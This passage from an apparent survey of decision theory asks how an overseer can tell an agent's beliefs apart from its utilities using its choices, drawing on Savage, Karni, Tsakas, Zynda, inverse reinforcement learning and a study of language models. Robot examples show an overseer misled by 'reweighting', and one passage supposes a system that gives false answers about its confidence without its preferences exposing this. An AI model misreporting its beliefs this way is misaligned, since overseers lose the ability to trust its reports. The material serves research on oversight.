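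Comparisons of confidence also rule out reweighting. In the lamp example, the product of probability and stake was 0.9 for each colour. If the robot thinks a red lamp is exactly as likely as three heads in a row from a fair coin, its probabilities are 0.125 for red and 0.875 for green. Its stakes are then 0.9/0.125 = 7.2 on red and 0.9/0.875, or about 1.03, on green.

This method derives numerical probabilities but takes the order of likelihood behind them as an input, so it would be misleading to say that it recovers belief from choice. Joyce accepts this, and adds that preferences alone can't guarantee coherent beliefs. An agent with bounded preferences can satisfy Bolker's axioms and Coherence while its confidence ranking breaks the laws of probability, because its preferences don't determine how some pairs of propositions compare in likelihood. Someone trying to derive the laws of probability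 from rational preference could reply that a rational agent has only the beliefs that its preferences force on it. Joyce answers that a person with mild desires would then be unable to compare the likelihood of very good and very bad things. Yet even a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can think some events unlikely.

This seems right about belief, but the overseer still has to find out the system's confidence ranking. If she offers it bets, the reweighting problem returns. If she asks it, she has to trust the answers, although she can check some of them against its preferences. In the two-path example, "L-world, left path" is less probable than "R-world" in every fitting pair, since c is below 1, so a system that claimed the opposite would contradict its preferences. But a system whose true c was zero could give answers that implied any other permitted value of c, and she couldn't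 detect this from its preferences.

The same work extends the method to judgements under a supposition, such as how likely a late delivery would be if the robot took the long road. The agent must rank propositions by likelihood and by desirability, even across different suppositions. The theorem then gives a unique probability function for each supposition and a single utility scale for all of them. The theorem also covers an agent that is certain of what it will do, since such an agent can still suppose that it does something else. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both use the theorem, because they disagree only about how an agent should revise its beliefs when it supposes that it performs an act.

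### Ranking the same events under many acts

In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) obtain unique probabilities without a separate ranking of likelihood. They start from a single act, such as Eve submitting a paper to a journal. Once she has chosen the journal, the state of the world determines whether it accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. Eve can rank events by how welcome they would be as news, including events such as "Alice handles the paper", which matter to her only because they affect the paper's chances.

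Their axioms for this ranking include versions of averaging and impartiality, so Eve's preferences can reveal which of two equally desirable events she thinks more likely. Another axiom is that only consequences matter to Eve, and there are finitely many of them. "The paper is accepted" must therefore be exactly as desirable as "the paper is accepted and Alice handled it".

The axioms guarantee a probability function and a utility function that fit the ranking, but other pairs fit too. The table applies the numbers from one of Samet and Schmeidler's examples to Eve.

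| | Rejected | Revision | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first description | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility, first description | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability, second description | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Utility, second description | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

In both descriptions, learning that the journal will either accept or reject the paper is exactly as welcome as learning that it wants a revision. The second description is a Bolker transformation of the first, with a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. Samet and Schmeidler show that the pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit always form a single line, ordered by optimism. A more optimistic Eve gives more probability to better consequences but gains relatively less from each further improvement. All the pairs agree on probabilities conditional on a consequence, such as the probability that Alice handled the paper given that the journal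 accepted it.

They then let the act vary. Eve now has a ranking of events for every act under which each consequence has some chance of occurring, and three axioms connect these rankings:

- The same events count as negligible under every act.
- If two acts have the same consequences throughout events A and B, Eve ranks A against B the same way under both.
- If A and B are equally desirable under each of two acts, Eve's preferences must reveal the same judgement of their likelihood under both.

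Exactly one probability function then fits the whole family of rankings, and the utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. This is because all the pairs for a single act give the same relative probabilities to equally desirable events, and almost any two events are equally desirable under some act. For example, Eve can imagine a journal that accepts every paper Alice or Bob handles and treats other papers in other ways. Under that act, "Alice handles it" and "Bob handles it" are equally good news, so Eve's ranking shows which she thinks is more likely. By the third axiom, the same answer holds for the real journal.

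The imaginary journal also illustrates a drawback of the theorem, which relies on impossible acts, as Savage's does. In addition, the theorem requires Eve's probabilities to be the same whichever act she considers, so it can't describe an agent that thinks its act influences the state or is evidence about it.

The theorem improves on Savage's in one respect. An agent's ranking of news can refute its axiom about consequences, whereas no choice could refute Savage's convention that a constant act has constant utility. If the consequences in Tsakas's example are sums of money, the axiom requires the wife to find "he recovers and I gain $10,000" no more welcome than "he stays paralysed and I gain $10,000". She obviously does find it more welcome, so the theorem doesn't apply to her when consequences are described this way. However, this evidence consists of attitudes to news, which Samet and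 Schmeidler acknowledge aren't choices. They suggest collecting these attitudes from what people report about their lives, or perhaps from brain measurements.

### Why learning doesn't expose reweighting

It might seem that an overseer could find out what a system believes by giving it evidence and watching its choices change. This doesn't work if she knows only how likely the evidence is in each state. Let ℓ(s) be the probability of the evidence in state s, which everyone agrees on. After updating, the agent values an act f at

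Σ ℓ(s)P(s)U(s, f(s)) / Σ ℓ(s)P(s).

Reweighting multiplies each P(s) by k(s) and divides the utilities in s by k(s). The factors cancel in the numerator. They change the denominator, but the denominator is the same for every act, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

Robots A and C rank every act alike, although A gives probability 0.5 to the bridge being out and C gives it 0.1. Suppose an inspector, who would report that the bridge is sound with probability 0.9 if the bridge is standing and 0.2 if it is out, makes that report.

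| | Probability that the bridge is out, after the report | Value of short road | Value of long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.18 | 8.2 | 6 |
| Robot C | 0.02 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

Both robots now take the short road. A second report, or a hundredth, wouldn't separate them either.

The overseer can tell robots A and C apart if she can set their probabilities directly. If she convinces both that the bridge is out one day in ten, robot A switches to the short road, as before, but robot C stays on the long one. Her announcement replaces the prior probability, whereas evidence only multiplies it. Tsakas describes several theories that use preferences under stipulated probabilities, and objects that they rely on hypothetical choices.

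The overseer also has to assume that the robot adopts her figure whatever it believed before. A robot with robot C's utilities would make the same switch as robot A if it responded to the announcement by lowering its probability from 1/10 to 1/82. This would be an odd reaction, but the robot's choices alone don't rule it out.

How often an agent makes each choice can provide evidence that a ranking doesn't. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) proves that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often an agent makes each choice under two sources of information, if one source is strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the observer knows how the signals depend on the state.

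An overseer might learn about a robot's beliefs from how often it takes the short road. Robot A expects a favourable report from the inspector 55% of the time, and robot C expects one 83% of the time. Each takes the short road only after a favourable report, so an overseer who saw a robot take it on 83% of days might conclude that it had robot C's beliefs. But this inference works only if the robot's expectations match the actual frequencies. If the bridge really is out one day in ten, robot A also receives a favourable report 83% of the time, and the overseer would mistake its false belief for robot C's unusual concern.

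She could try to test the robot's expectations first. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2015) shows how to check whether an agent's beliefs match the frequencies by comparing its choices with what happened. But the model assumes that utilities don't depend on the state, and she doesn't know whether the robot's do.

### Bets on events the agent can influence

Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* adds evidence from actions the agent takes to change the probabilities of events. An agent makes an observation, then chooses an action and a bet. The action changes the probabilities of different effects, and the bet pays money depending on which effect occurs. For example, a person might see the result of a cholesterol test, choose a diet and an exercise regime, and buy health insurance. The agent ranks all strategies, which are rules that assign an action and a bet to each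 observation.

Karni uses constant-utility bets to identify a strategy's probabilities, which reweighting might otherwise make unidentifiable because a strategy is a kind of policy. The payments in these bets exactly offset the difference in utility between one effect and another. Suppose a robot can drive slowly or fast, its parcel may arrive damaged, and its overseer pays it in credits that it values. Learning that the road is wet changes the chance of damage at each speed, which normally changes how strongly the robot prefers one speed to the other. If the overseer finds a payment scheme under which a wet road doesn't change that preference, the robot must be indifferent to whether the parcel is damaged under that scheme.

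Suppose one such scheme pays 10 credits for an intact parcel and 13 for a damaged one, and another pays 20 and 26. If the robot's utility rises in proportion to credits, a credit is worth 10/13 as much to the robot when the parcel is damaged as when it is intact.

Karni's theorem gives a strategy the value

Σ μ(x)[Σ π(θ|x, a)u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)],

where a and b are the action and bet that the strategy prescribes on observation x. The outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over effects θ. The probability of an observation is μ(x), the utility of a payment can vary with the effect, and v(a) is the action's direct cost or benefit. The probabilities are unique under these main assumptions:

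- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and the agent's preferences about what to do after one observation don't depend on its plans for the others.
- For a given effect, the relative value of different payments doesn't depend on the action or the observation.
- The agent doesn't value information for its own sake.
- For every bet, there is a constant-utility bet that the agent finds equally good, whatever the action and observation.

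The last assumption is demanding. If no payment could make up for some effect, such as a serious injury, there are no constant-utility bets and the method doesn't work.

### When the wrong prior gives wrong predictions

Karni also reports a result that seems to conflict with the argument about learning. In insurance problems, an observer who describes an agent's present preferences correctly but attributes the wrong prior to it can mispredict its preferences after it gets new information. An insurer who used such a prediction to revise a policy might offer one that the customer would accept but that wouldn't induce the care the insurer expected.

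The conflict disappears once we count the actions. Suppose the road is wet one day in five, and a sensor shows this before the robot chooses its speed. Each credit is actually worth 1 to the robot whether or not the parcel is damaged, and speed itself doesn't affect its utility. If the overseer promises 10 credits whatever happens, the robot doesn't care how fast it drives, whether the road is wet or dry. The table compares this description with a reweighted one that doubles the odds of damage and halves the value of a credit when the parcel is damaged. To match the robot's indifference before the sensor reading, the reweighted description must also multiply all utilities by 1.1 at the slow speed and by 1.4 at the fast one.

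| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of damage, original description | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The same, after a wet reading | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Chance of damage, reweighted description | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| The same, after a wet reading | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Value of 10 credits, reweighted description | 10 | 10 |
| The same, after a wet reading | 8.5 | 7.8 |

Both descriptions fit the robot's preferences before the reading, and both are updated on the reading by Bayes' rule with the same likelihoods. But an overseer using the reweighted description would predict that the robot prefers to drive slowly on a wet road, when it is actually indifferent.

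When the inspector reported on the bridge, updating divided every act's value by the same number, so the division couldn't affect the ranking. Here, the probability of a wet reading in the reweighted description is 0.24 for slow and 0.26 for fast, so updating divides the two values by different numbers. Karni's uniqueness result depends on the same fact. If a reweighting changes the denominator by different amounts for different actions, it changes how the agent ranks those actions after an observation, so the error can be detected from its choices.

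The framework excludes the reweighted description because that description makes a credit's value depend on the robot's speed. Without the factors of 1.1 and 1.4, the description would fail even before the reading, since it would value a certain 10 credits at 9.1 for slow and 7.1 for fast. A fixed penalty for driving fast couldn't repair this, because the gap grows with the number of credits. So the agent's influence helps separate beliefs from utilities only if we assume that its actions don't change what the payments are worth to it. Baccelli's example of costly effort calls this kind of assumption into question.

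*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify an agent's beliefs even if the agent cannot influence events. Some economists have concluded that such influence is necessary.

### Using a proxy

Tsakas proposes a method that also works for events that have already happened. The observer measures the agent's belief about a proxy, a related question to which the agent is otherwise indifferent, rather than its belief about something it cares about.

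In Tsakas's example, the paralysed man enters a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo, but not which he received. Once she knew whether he had recovered, she wouldn't care which it was. The observer offers her bets on the drug that apply only if he recovers, and other bets that apply only if he doesn't. Suppose these show that her probability that he got the drug is 0.8 given that he recovers, and 0.4 given that he stays paralysed. If q is her overall probability that he will recover, then

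0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5,

so q is 0.25. The probability that he got the drug and recovers is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which leaves 0.05 for recovering on the placebo. Since half the patients get the placebo, her probability that he will recover without the drug is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10.

Reweighting can't affect the two conditional probabilities. Money may be worth more to her if he recovers, but if he does, it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo, so the factor cancels. Her indifference about the insurance policy now also reveals her utilities. With a 0.10 chance of recovery, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. That is implausibly high, but the numbers are only illustrative.

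The method requires four conditions:

- Given the state, the agent doesn't care about the proxy.
- Some fact about the proxy leaves the agent's original belief unchanged. Here it is that he received the placebo.
- The agent accepts the publicly known probabilities for the proxy.
- The probabilities of the proxy's values in the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this just means that the proxy is correlated with the state.

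The proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states. For example, an overseer measuring a robot's beliefs about ten possible conditions of a bridge would need a proxy with at least ten values.

She could use this method to tell robots A and C apart. Suppose both know that one company built half of all bridges, and neither cares who built a bridge once it knows whether the bridge is standing. If a robot's probability that the company built this bridge is 0.95 given that it is out and 0.45 given that it is standing, its probability that the bridge is out must be 0.1, since 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.5. That robot could be C. Robot A considers the bridge equally likely to be out or standing, so its two answers must average 0.5, as 0.7 and 0.3 do.

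Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is easier to believe that the wife doesn't care about the drug for its own sake than that she doesn't care about her husband's health. Tsakas points out, though, that choices can sometimes refute the first three conditions but never verify them. If the robot did care who built the bridge, perhaps because the same company built the robot, the overseer would get a definite but wrong answer.

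### When one side is already known

An overseer who knows all the agent's probabilities can rule out every Bolker transformation and reweighting except those that only rescale utility or change its additive constants. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes these probabilities are known, but many rewards still fit the agent's choices because of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

The probabilities she uses have to match what the agent believes, however, and that can differ from how the environment really works. Suppose the overseer sees robot A take the long road and assumes that it knows the true one-in-ten chance that the bridge is out. If one-hour and three-hour deliveries are worth 10 and 6, she infers that the utility L of a lost parcel satisfies

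0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × L < 6,

so L must be below −30. Robot A's real figure is 0, so she has mistaken it for something like robot B.

She can also start from what the agent wants and recover what it believes. Suppose she knows that a robot cares only about earning a single reward. She offers it a choice between a lamp, which gives the reward if it is red, and a random device, which gives the reward with probability p. If the robot prefers the lamp when p is 0.1 and the device when p is 0.2, it assigns red a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Each further comparison can halve this interval, so seven more would narrow it to a width of less than 0.001.

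This requires the reward to have the same value to the robot whether the lamp is red or green, and fixing the size of a payment doesn't guarantee that. Baccelli gives an example of two currencies that have equal value if a certain event occurs. If it doesn't, a unit of the first is worth half a unit of the second. From the same choices, an observer would infer that the agent gives the event a probability of 1/2 if she assumes the first currency has constant value, and 1/3 if she assumes the second does.

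Choices between interventions can reveal beliefs about causes as well. Suppose a robot wants the bridge to be standing and doesn't care about the lamp itself. It would welcome the news that the lamp is green, but if it thinks that the lamp only indicates the bridge's condition, it wouldn't give anything up to have an engineer switch the lamp to green. If it would, it must think that switching the lamp makes the bridge more likely to be standing. The most it would give up depends on the product

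[P(standing if the lamp is set to green) − P(standing if the lamp is set to red)] × [U(standing) − U(out)].

The overseer can therefore tell from the robot's choices that it believes in such an influence, but she can't calculate how strong it thinks the influence is without knowing how much the bridge matters to it.

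## The decision rule is assumed as well

An overseer can infer an agent's beliefs from bets, proxies and interventions only if the overseer knows how the agent turns beliefs and utilities into choices. Savage's result that exactly one probability function fits an agent's preferences likewise assumes that the agent maximises expected utility with the same utilities in every state. Under a different rule, other functions fit the same preferences, and some of them aren't probability functions.

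### Zynda's rival to the probability function

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave the best-known example in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Take an agent that maximises expected utility with probability function p, and define a new function b by

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. To value an act, we multiply the utility of each result by the b-value of the event that produces it, subtract the utility once, and add up:

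Σ [b(E)u(E) − u(E)].

Since b(E) − 1 = 9p(E), the total is nine times the expected utility. The two rules therefore rank all acts the same way. The table applies both rules to robot B, which thinks the bridge is out one day in ten.

| | Expected utility | Zynda's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief that the bridge is standing | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Degree of belief that the bridge is out | 0.1 | 1.9 |
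| Value of short road | 9 − 4 = 5 | (91 − 10) + (−76 + 40) = 45 |
| Value of long road | 6 | 60 − 6 = 54 |

The new degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The bridge is certainly either standing or out, and certainty has a b-value of 10, so the b-values of the two possibilities should add up to 10. They are 9.1 and 1.9, which add up to 11.

The two columns may describe the same robot. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft, compares them to two scales for length. We normally add lengths when we lay rods end to end, but we could replace each length m with 10 to the power m and multiply instead, without changing the rods. The draft proposes that two theories are notational variants if we can translate each one's beliefs and utilities separately, value by value, so that every combination yields the same preferences. Zynda's rule meets this condition.

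Zynda concluded, more radically, that only what all the fitting functions share is real. On the usual reading, this leaves just the order of likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that we then can't say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. Such differences seem to explain, for example, why some bets need more thought than others. The draft adds that Zynda's inference would also fail for length, because the two scales don't share addition, yet sums on the ordinary scale still represent something real about rods.

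Other rivals fail the translation test, and these should worry an overseer more. Suppose robot D thinks the bridge is out one day in five, but weights chances as Buchak's agent does. It gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.9 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.1. Starting from the worst result, it values the short road at

−40 + 0.9 × (10 + 40) = 5,

as robot B does. Robot D ranks all nine acts exactly as robot B does, because its weight for each event equals robot B's probability for that event. But an overseer deciding whether to send a repair crew would want to know whether the robot's estimate was one in ten or one in five.

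She can separate these two with a random device whose chances both robots accept. She offers each robot a choice between two bets, one that wins if the bridge is out and one that wins if the device comes up. Either bet gives a one-hour delivery if it wins and a three-hour delivery if it loses. Robot B is indifferent when the device has a 10% chance of coming up, and robot D when it has a 20% chance. The weighting doesn't affect these results, because the two bets have the same prizes and the weighting changes equal chances equally.

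Even this test doesn't eliminate every rival. Another robot could have degrees of belief equal to the square roots of robot B's probabilities, and square them before acting on them. It would match robot B on every bet, including those on the device. Its degrees of belief that the bridge is standing and that it is out would be about 0.95 and 0.32, which add up to more than 1.

### The case against defining beliefs by a theorem

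Many decision theorists have hoped to say what beliefs and utilities are by pointing to the functions in a representation theorem. Meacham and Weisberg's argument against this has four premises:

1. A representation theorem shows that we can describe an agent with suitable preferences as maximising expected utility. It doesn't show that the agent does so.
2. To get from the description to the agent's actual beliefs and desires, we need a further assumption, which is either a claim about psychology or a stipulation about what our words mean.
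3. The psychological claim either conflicts with the evidence or has no evidence in its favour.
4. A stipulation introduces new terms, which needn't pick out the beliefs and desires we wanted to understand.

They illustrate the gap in the first premise with Sherlock Holmes. A blow to the head gives Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires without changing his preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem therefore yields his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

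The psychological claim in the third premise has several versions. If the claim is that people maximise expected utility, ordinary behaviour counts against it. For example, many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. If the claim is only that people come close, Meacham and Weisberg reply that rival theories at the same level of abstraction predict choices better. The most cautious version is about what our beliefs would be if our preferences satisfied the axioms. But people could come to satisfy them in many ways, including by following another rule or by having utilities that vary with the state, and we have no evidence about which it would be.

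The fourth premise matters because decision theory is supposed to give advice. If "belief" and "utility" just mean whatever functions the theorem supplies, anyone who has beliefs and utilities already maximises expected utility, and telling them to do so is pointless.

Most of the evidence for the third premise concerns humans, and an artificial agent could be different. An engineer who wrote a robot's planner might know that it multiplies probabilities by utilities. But she would know this from the code, not from the theorem, so the example supports the first premise.

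One reply denies that beliefs are hidden facts that an interpretation could get wrong. On a view associated with Donald Davidson and David Lewis, an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, and a good interpretation makes the agent as reasonable as it can. The norm of rationality then selects the decision rule. This reply is more plausible if an interpretation must make sense of an agent's evidence as well as its choices, as Lewis required. An interpreter who knew that a robot had seen the bridge out on one day in ten would then prefer the description of robot B to that of robot A. But robot A does have a badly wrong belief, and an overseer who interpreted the robot too charitably would miss it.

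Simplicity is another possible reason to prefer the standard description, since Zynda's rule has an extra term and robot D needs a weighting function that robot B doesn't. If two descriptions are notational variants, we learn nothing new about the agent by choosing the simpler one. If they are real rivals, as with robots B and D, simplicity is at most a reason to guess that the agent is robot B.

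The most convincing reply is to prefer functions that explain more than choice. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are connected to perception, memory, fear and anger, and that degrees of belief help to explain what people assert. We would have much better reason to call a probability function the agent's belief if it accounted for all this than if it only fitted the agent's bets. But anyone who gives this reply accepts their main point, because the reply uses evidence that no preference ranking contains. Meacham and Weisberg recommend treating degrees of belief as theoretical notions that need support from psychology.

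### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

Zynda kept the agent's preferences fixed and varied the decision rule slightly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows any rule. In the paper, an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. The system knows the environment and the person's whole policy, and tries to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

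Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. The table shows three ways to split the policy "short on green, long on red" into a planner and a reward function.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the highest reward |
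| −1 for following the policy, 0 otherwise | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Follows this policy whatever the reward |

The robot in the first row wants what it does, the robot in the second wants the opposite and always fails to get it, and the robot in the third wants nothing. Watching for longer can't tell us which description is right, because the observer already knows everything the robot would do. Much of the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, disappears if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments.

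An assistant can't guarantee a small shortfall by acting cautiously either. A policy's shortfall is the gap between its result and the best possible result under a given reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall any policy could have under any reward function. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

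In other areas of machine learning, a preference for simple hypotheses often solves problems like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both:

1. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
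2. Each pair in the table takes only a few lines more than a program for the policy. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. A pair that matches our judgement of the person has to say which of their actions are mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information. Such a pair is likely to be more complex.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, adds only a few lines. So even if we somehow found the right pair, one with exactly opposite goals would be about as simple.

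Someone could design a programming language in which the right pair could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. But choosing a language because it makes the right pair short would require already knowing which pair is right.

The reversed pair may again be only a change of notation. If a reward is only whatever the planner acts on, "minimises −R" and "maximises R" seem to describe the same agent, and they would apparently pass the draft's translation test. They differ once someone uses the reward for another purpose. For example, an assistant that tried to increase the person's reward would do opposite things under the two descriptions.

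### Which assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) divides an agent's parameters into those the analyst fixes in advance and those she infers from behaviour. She might, for example, fix what a clinician is trying to achieve and infer how aggressively the clinician treats patients. The analyst has to fix some parameters to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but she doesn't have to assume perfect rationality.

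Weaker assumptions can still be false. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent's policy can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate. They think no simple model could fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour.

Even the correct model of an agent's decision rule may not be enough to recover its reward. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of hours until it arrives. Offered 10 now or 15 in an hour, it takes the 10, since 15/2 is 7.5. Ten hours earlier, it would have preferred to wait for the 15, since 15/12 is more than 10/11. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for agents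 like this one, whose discounting isn't exponential, observed behaviour generally doesn't determine the reward well enough to identify the best policy.

Economists study the same inference problem and call it dynamic discrete choice. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two fields resolve the ambiguity with different assumptions because they have different goals. A bad choice of assumptions can cause errors when the environment changes, because two reward functions that predict the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another.

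### Theorems that assume less than expected utility

Some theorems reduce what the observer has to assume by using only a small part of the agent's preferences. Neth (2025), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, obtains a unique probability function for agents that may violate expected utility badly. They may make the Allais choices, for instance, or regard most options as incomparable. They may even choose a lottery that is worse by any reasonable standard. In one experiment, most people preferred the second of these lotteries:

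- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

The first lottery is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more.

Neth's axioms apply only to bets that give a better prize if some event happens and a worse prize otherwise. If the agent would rather stake the better prize on X than on Y, it thinks X more likely. The axioms require the following:

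- The agent prefers some outcome to another, and its choice of event doesn't depend on the prizes.
- For a given pair of prizes, its ranking of these bets is complete and transitive.
- A bet is never better than getting the better prize for certain, or worse than getting the worse prize for certain.
- Adding the same extra way of winning to two bets doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- The agent can divide the possibilities as finely as the measurement needs.

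The proof also gives the overseer a way to measure the agent's probability for an event. She divides the possibilities into n equally likely parts and finds the largest k for which the agent thinks the event is at least as likely as k of the parts combined. As n grows, k/n approaches the agent's probability. If she uses the 64 possible sequences of six fair coin tosses, robot B thinks the bridge being out is at least as likely as 6 of them combined but not 7, so her estimate is 6/64, or about 0.094. With ten tosses, it is 102/1,024, or about 0.0996.

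This procedure gives the correct figure of 0.2 for robot D, even though D weights chances oddly. The overseer could then notice that D's choices between roads don't maximise expected utility by D's own beliefs, and advise or repair it. Neth argues that theorems like Ramsey's and Savage's can't support such advice, because they measure the beliefs only of agents that already follow it.

But the procedure gives the wrong answer for robot C. Robot C thinks the bridge is out one day in ten and cares nine times as much about deliveries on those days. It is therefore indifferent between staking a faster delivery on the bridge being out and staking it on the bridge standing, so the procedure gives 0.5 instead of 0.1. Neth's axioms relax the rule for combining chances and prizes, but to read the result as a belief we still have to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent in every state.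 The axioms also exclude agents that enjoy gambling for its own sake and agents that can't compare the likelihood of some events. The theorem yields no utilities, so recovering those would require a further rule.

The result is also unique only among probability functions. Meacham and Weisberg, for example, replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8. The order stays the same, so the new numbers fit every bet in the procedure. Neth is inclined to accept that the order is psychologically real and the numbers are a device for describing it.

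Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, instead drops the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. He builds on Ramsey's method to obtain both credences and utilities. Suppose a robot values a prize at 10 and no prize at 0. It finds a bet for the prize on "the bridge is out" as good as a sure 2, and one on "a flood has put the bridge out" as good as a sure 3. Ramsey's method gives credences of 0.2 and 0.3, although the second event can't happen without the first. No probability function can rate the second event as more likely, but a person or a robot could easily do so by mistake.

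Elliott still has to assume that the agent maximises expected utility for a limited class of gambles, because the method relies on this assumption to turn preferences into numbers. If robot D's weighting also applied to those gambles, the method would give its weights as its credences. Elliott doesn't think that preferences fully determine credences, because credences also depend on how an agent responds to perception and reasoning.

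### Whether the rule describes the agent

Mathematics can show whether a rule leaves only one fitting pair, but whether the agent follows that rule is an empirical question. Either condition can hold without the other. The robot in the two-path example may value propositions exactly as Jeffrey's rule requires, yet its ranking doesn't determine c. For robot D, expected utility gives a single answer, 0.1, if the overseer adds enough prizes of intermediate value to the bets on the bridge, but that answer is wrong. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* likewise says that the unique probability function in theorems in Savage's tradition needn't measure the agent's confidence.

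More choices of the same kind can make the answer more precise without making it more accurate. Some choices refute a rule. For example, the bets on the random device would show that robot D doesn't maximise expected utility. But an overseer who had only seen the robot bet on the bridge would have no particular reason to offer those bets, because expected utility maximisation would already fit everything the robot had done.

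## What has been inferred from the choices of AI systems

An overseer can record an AI system's inputs and outputs. If she can query the system as often as she likes, she can estimate the probability of each output given each input, which describes the system's policy. This record doesn't contain a ranking of propositions, acts or policies, so she can't apply the theorems to it directly. She can either attribute beliefs and goals to the policy itself, or ask the system questions and build a ranking from its answers.

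### Attributing beliefs and goals to a policy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) formalise this idea mathematically, using a policy as the data. They don't start from preferences because a theorist can't infer preferences from behaviour without already knowing the agent's beliefs.

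In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a system receives a sensor value and produces an action at each step. The theorist imagines an environment, called a teleo-environment, that responds to each action with a new sensor value. At each step, the environment also registers whether the system succeeds, though the system may be unable to observe this. If no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment than the system's own, the theorist may treat the system as if it believed it was there and wanted to succeed. The teleo-environment represents both the belief and the goal, and it needn't resemble the system's real surroundings.

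Suppose the robot at the fork takes the short road on green and the long road on red. This policy is optimal in an environment where the lamp always shows the bridge's true condition and success means arriving by the fastest usable road. It is also optimal in an environment where the robot can no longer succeed once it departs from this policy. One can construct an environment of the second kind for any deterministic policy, so finding one that fits is no evidence that a system is an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing such an environment would often be useful, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better. The attributions that fit also don't form a simple family like the Bolker transformations.

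One of their examples shows how an observer can misread a system's belief by getting its goal slightly wrong. Suppose the system's goal is at least one success, and its first step succeeds with probability 0.9. Without knowing the result, it must choose between action A, which will succeed if the first step did, and action B, which will succeed if the first step failed. It should take B, because this guarantees at least one success, while A leaves the chance at 0.9. An observer who thought the system was trying to succeed on the second step would infer that it believed the first had failed, although it could be 90% confident that the first had succeeded.

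Language models raise a further problem for this approach because their policies are usually randomised. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it can be optimal only if all of them are. If a model samples from its whole vocabulary, every possible reply has some probability, so over a conversation of limited length its policy could be optimal only in an environment where every reply was equally good. To attribute a goal that favours some replies over others, the observer has to allow for noise in the model's choices, as the experiments below do.

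### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The probability a language model states might have nothing to do with how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, first released in February 2026, using four medical diagnosis tasks. Two tasks used patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used statistical models of fever and crying in children, built by an expert in paediatric medicine. The researchers sampled 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, for DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same evidence and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

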